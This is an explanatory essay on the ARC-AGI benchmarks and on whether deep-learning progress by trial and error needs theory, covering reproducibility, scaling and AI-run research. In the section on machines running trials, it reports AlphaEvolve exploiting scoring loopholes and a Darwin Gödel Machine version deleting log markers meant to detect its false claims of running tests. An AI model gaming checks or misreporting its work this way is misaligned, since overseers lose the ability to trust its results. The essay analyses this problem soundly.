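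People who gave up on a level are left out of its ranking, which made the human baseline harder for Astra to beat on the hardest levels. But the testers earned their bonus for finishing games, however many moves they took. A person can quickly press a key to see what happens, and would find it tedious to think for ten minutes first. A model that reasons at length before each move therefore has an advantage when only moves are counted.

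People still cost far less than machines on these games. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $315 each. The human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of that fee paid for their time. The foundation calculates that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

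Action counts also do not measure what a player knew before the game began. Chollet's definition counts built-in knowledge against a system, and nobody can say how much of Astra's training was relevant. Because the games were hidden, Astra could not have remembered their solutions, but it may have trained on thousands of similar games, a danger the foundation had identified before launch. The human testers also had prior experience, and many had presumably played video games. The result is strong evidence that Astra learns new games of this kind from very little play, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently it would learn with only the knowledge a person has.

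Some researchers approach that question by training networks from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network in an hour and a half, using only the ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the test still unsaturated as a measure of learning from little data, excluding language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. By December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is far below the winner's score, but such networks cannot draw on the large amounts of internet text used to train language models.

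Designers can also supply the knowledge by hand. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules, guided by pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-placed entry in the 2025 contest scored slightly lower on the private puzzles. Readers therefore cannot tell from a score alone whether it came from vast training, learning on the spot or the designers' own insight.

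### Why the organisers do not call it AGI

The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. It notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true at work or in conversation. The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and these games test only a small sample of those skills. The contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the fully private games under the contest's hardware limits, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

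One objection to the tests is that the organisers set a new goal whenever a machine reaches the old one. The foundation wrote in April that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human action efficiency across the private games. Astra did this on the semi-private half, with its memory features on, and the organisers turned to the next test. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had raised the possibility that the low scores at the time were temporary and would rise with better memory, and that the same would happen with ARC-AGI-4, which was already in preparation.

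The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it describes the remaining gap between machines and people as a moving target by definition. This fits Chollet's proposal that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. By that standard, the time each test lasts is more informative than any single score. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3. Poetiq passed the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles nine months after the test's launch, and Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. Designers are finding it harder to write short tests that ordinary people pass and machines fail, as one would expect if the gap were closing, at least for tasks that fit on a screen and have a definite answer.

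The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. The organisers regard the year's mathematical results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through a problem once somebody has stated it formally. They want to know whether it can do more.

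Such a test may have to give up the principle behind the first three, that ordinary people can do the tasks. Most people can see that coloured squares fall, but few ever have an idea that is new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 requires such ideas, a machine could fail it and still have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult. If it asks only for ideas that are new to the player, ordinary people could again provide the comparison, but the designers would need a way to tell whether the machine had invented an idea or read it somewhere.

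## Does trial and error need a theory to guide it?

Entrants in the ARC contests did not have to know why their methods worked. Researchers argued about this approach in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists found useful ways to make glass and dye cloth, but also thought they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi did not mind if photo-sharing services relied on methods that nobody understood, but he wanted health care to rely on something firmer.

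One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers that pass between a network's layers during training. It usually makes training much faster. Its inventors thought it worked by protecting each layer from changes in the layers before it. In 2018 researchers at MIT tested this by adding noise after the rescaling to bring those changes back. The network still trained about as well, so the inventors' explanation was probably wrong.

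In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. Engineers built telescopes before anyone had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics, because theorists seldom study a complicated thing until it has practical importance. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because training was not guaranteed to succeed.

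The steam engine is a favourable comparison for trial and error, because anyone could see whether it pumped water. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, makes a less favourable comparison with cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical basis. A cipher that its designers could not break looked secure until somebody else broke it. Practice can advance far ahead of theory if tests reveal the failures, so much of the dispute depends on how often a trial in AI gives the wrong answer.

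### The best of twenty useless changes

Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a network, none of which affects its performance. The scores will still vary, because each training run starts from different random parameters and uses the examples in a different order. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the best of the 20 will score, on average, about 0.9 points above the original network's average. There is a 37% chance that at least one will score at least a full point above it. If five teams each publish a winner of this kind and a sixth team combines them, the published gains will add up to about 4.7 points on average, but the combined network will perform no better than the original.

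The obvious remedy is to repeat the runs. When the team trains its winner again from a new random start, the expected advantage falls back to zero. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of half a point, the team would need about 16 runs of the new network and 16 of the old one. If it allows for having tried 20 changes, it would need about 30 of each. Few teams can do that with a large model. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that five runs can be too few. They ran one reinforcement learning method ten times with the same settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the results looked like those of two different methods.

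A team cannot tell from repeated runs whether a change helps only on the questions in the test. To find out, it needs a second set of questions that it uses only once.

In a *Science* article that MindBlog (2018) quotes, Rahimi also recommended running ablations and using "sliced analysis" to find where a method has become worse while its average improved. Chollet complained in the same article that researchers relied on "folklore and magic spells" to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes after each mistake.

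Ablation can mislead when two parts of a network do the same job. Removing either one alone makes no difference, so a careless team could conclude that the network needs neither.

### Improvements that did not carry over

In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending products, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods, properly adjusted, often beat six of those seven. The original researchers had typically spent more effort adjusting their own method than the ones they compared it with, which gives the new method more chances to look good.

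In a larger study, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. They used one shared set-up and a model with about 220 million parameters. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped were mostly minor or came from the same codebase the researchers used, which suggests that many of the published gains depended on details of the original software.

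In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They trained 19 modified networks, each with 1.2 billion parameters and 23 billion training tokens, and compared average scores on 12 tests. Three runs of the unmodified network averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six modifications seemed to help and six seemed to hurt. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the improvements remained.

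The best change was Softpick, which alters how the network divides its attention between earlier tokens. Normally every token gets some share. With four tokens and shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, Softpick subtracts the equal share of 0.25 from each and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0. Softpick gained 0.9 points, whereas the best of 19 useless changes would gain about 0.4 by chance.

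Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because three runs give only a rough idea of how much scores vary. Zhao and colleagues also compared three runs of Softpick with three of the original and got a *p*-value of 0.0053. Correcting for the 19 comparisons by multiplying the *p*-value by 19 raises it to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05.

When the researchers moved to three billion parameters, training with the other surviving improvement broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The improvements that did train at this size ranked in a different order than before. Every network used the settings that suited the original, so some of the rejected ideas might have done better with settings of their own.

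The study also gives a reason not to judge modifications by loss alone. One modification raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. This mismatch occurred only with certain changes to attention. Another modification raised the loss by 13% and did about as badly on the tests as its loss would suggest.

### What theory missed and what it saved

Theory also has a poor record. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Recht and colleagues took a standard collection of 50,000 photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one. Networks still learned the random labels for all the training photographs, which they could do only by memorising them. They did no better than guessing on new photographs, whereas one of these networks got between 86% and 89% of new photographs right when trained on the true labels.

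Classical learning theory could not explain the second result. It guarantees good performance on new cases only when a method cannot fit random labels, because only then does a good fit show that the labels have a pattern. The network and training procedure were the same in both experiments, so any guarantee based only on those also had to hold for the random labels, where performance on new cases can be no better than guessing. A researcher who trusted the theory would have chosen a much smaller network and probably a worse one. Nguyen reports that later work has given important insights into why large networks generalise, but would consider it a major advance if such analysis gave practical guidance in realistic experiments.

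Theory has been more useful for choosing settings. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and a developer cannot train a huge model fifty times to find the right one. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to carry settings over from small networks to large ones by studying what happens as a network's width, the number of units in each layer, goes to infinity.

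Suppose a unit adds up signals from *n* other units, and each training step changes every weight by about the learning rate. If the changes mostly push the unit's output in the same direction, the output shifts by an amount proportional to *n*. In a network 16 times as wide, the same learning rate would shift it 16 times as far, which could make training fail. Under the most common training methods, the rule for weights between the inner layers is therefore to divide the learning rate by 16. A developer who finds that 0.008 works best at a width of 256 would use 0.0005 at a width of 4,096.

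Yang and colleagues found settings for a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published model of that size, and the search used only 7% as much compute as one full training run. The team still found the best settings by trial and error, but theory let them run the search on a small model.

Zhao and colleagues could also have used theory to anticipate problems with the modification that failed at three billion parameters. It moved a rescaling step to a position that earlier analysis had linked to unstable training in deep networks.

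*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that pieces like these are starting to form a "mechanics" of learning. Its examples include infinitely wide or deep networks and simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, such as the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2013 that a deep linear network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and learns a pattern twice as strong in about half the time. Real networks often learn in a similar order.

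This is a modest achievement compared with physics. The same theory of gravity covers a falling stone and the Moon, as Nguyen points out, while deep learning has few theories that hold far outside the conditions in which researchers found them. A theory of learning would also not be a theory of intelligence, because it might predict exactly how low a network's loss will go without predicting whether a system with that loss can learn a new job.

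### Where the gains came from

Trial and error would describe the field poorly if most progress came from deeper understanding. To find out whether it did, researchers have tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Even so, they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger training runs.

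In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual ideas behind those savings, which they estimated at 22,000-fold over the period. When they removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold saving. Adding innovations that others had measured brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from a single change, the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so most of it had not shown up in small experiments. Including it brought the saving they could explain to 6,930-fold.

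This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve AI through many experiments on small models. Such a search may reject the most valuable ideas because their benefits appear only at scale. This is also a reason to doubt the rejections by Zhao and colleagues, although testing at two sizes is better than testing at one.

Data may matter as much as network design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient, whereas halving the compute needed every eight months for six years would make it 512 times as efficient. The studies used different measures, but given Gundlach's result, one would expect the smaller figure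 from small models.

Patel and Han warn that better data may help large models less, because large models can absorb poor text that would crowd out useful learning in a small model. They also think efficiency understates the value of the changes in method, because many of them made large training runs possible.

Theory contributed little to most of these gains. Developers run experiments to find which documents improve a model, then filter text with programs that learn from the results. Zhao and colleagues' unmodified network included SwiGLU, a component now standard in language models. When Noam Shazeer introduced it in a 2020 paper, he offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

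Frieder, whose December 2026 entry scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, gives a similar account of a whole system. Several AI agents each wrote and tested programs for a puzzle, and another agent revised their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Frieder credits the result to many such choices and says there was "no silver bullet".

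Some of those choices were only about fitting the model onto the contest's computers. Its 176 billion parameters take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. At three bits each they would take up 66 gigabytes, and the four chips available for ARC-AGI-2 hold 96. Compression doesn't make a model more intelligent, but this entry would have scored zero without it. If a system has several such parts, an ablation would attribute the entire score to each of them, so nobody can divide the score neatly among them.

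Frieder's and Gundlach's accounts are reasonably compatible. Many small choices can decide a contest among teams that all use Transformers, even though one design change mattered more than all the others combined over ten years.

### When machines run the trials

AI systems now do some of the trial and error themselves. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, another program scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. It also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%.

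AlphaEvolve suits problems like these because a computer can check the answer exactly. When the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues used it on 67 problems later that year, it was also very good at finding loopholes in the scoring. If a scoring program allowed small numerical errors, for example, AlphaEvolve would search for invalid answers that the program would accept.

In 2025, researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. It raised its own score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, the researchers wanted it to stop claiming to have run tests it hadn't run, and they used markers in its logs to detect false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

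By late 2026 the AI companies were handing much larger parts of their research to AI agents, with uneven results. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

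Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's own capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much if people are still slow to decide what to try or have to wait for computers to run it.

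Outsiders have trouble checking such statements. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A sudden fall in loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record that seemed to show research speeding up. The record covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns only to predict the next token. It gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was not in their training data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and therefore proposes tracking how well models predict text.

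overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowered it by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The diminishing returns in scaling laws would suggest that the decline should slow down, not speed up.

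AI's growing part in research could explain the change, but so could more ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A delay like that would produce a flat line followed by a steep one even if people did all the research at a constant pace. This explanation fits the dates well, and gw reasonably treats it as the default.

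The early part of the line may also be too flat. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Suppose one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, and another into 900 tokens with a loss of 1.00 each. Both have a total loss of 900 and predict the file equally well, but the second looks worse per token. Such a change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be, since OpenAI used only a small sample of code.

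Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

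Measured by perplexity, OpenAI's progress became several times faster in 2026, but the capability indexes show no matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Perplexity measures single predictions, so it cannot detect this difference. Nobody has tested the explanation yet.

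Earlier accelerations in capability had a clearer cause. The Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Their speedup may have come from the same benefit of reinforcement learning, a year later, rather than from AI that helps with research.

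Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that AI progress accelerated in 2024 on three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at these conditions. If so, progress sped up mainly where developers had a score they could train on.

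### Why cheap trials still need a trustworthy score

Automation makes trials easier to run, but running more of them also makes it more likely that errors in the score decide the result. The table again covers useless changes whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, with the added assumption that one change in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the test.

| Number of trials | Average lead of the best useless change | Chance that at least one change exploits the flaw |
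|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 points | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 10% |
| 100,000 | 2.2 points | Over 99.9% |

Luck is a smaller problem than a flaw in the test. It grows slowly, and a team can deal with it by retesting the winning change. A change that exploits a flaw will keep winning, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's change would have done with its markers gone. An automated search could find the flaw in an afternoon and build all its later work on it, even though a small research group might use the same test for years without harm.

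Researchers can guard against misleading scores by changing the test, keeping part of it secret and examining what the winning system does. These methods work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check most answers. They work less well for abilities that take months to show, such as learning a job, or for failures that nobody has thought to look for. A theory would help in those cases if it could predict how a system will behave in conditions that nobody can test.

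The evidence so far does not show that the field needs a theory to guide trial and error in order to keep improving its scores. Researchers found the Transformer and most of what came after it by trial and error. The best reason to expect this to change is that testing at full size is expensive. If small experiments often give the wrong ranking for large models, developers will have to pay for large experiments or find rules for deciding which small results to trust. One such rule exists for learning rates, but there may not be many more.

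Researchers could test directly whether trial and error needs theory. Two teams would start with the same model and computing budget, and both could use AI agents to run as many small trials as the budget allowed. One team could also use theory to choose its trials and predict which results would hold at a hundred times the size. An outside group would then train both teams' chosen designs at that size, several times each, and score them on tests neither team had seen. If theory helps, the team using it should waste fewer large runs and predict their results more accurately. If the team without theory did just as well over several rounds, that would support LeCun's comparison of AI to steam engines over Rahimi's comparison to alchemy.
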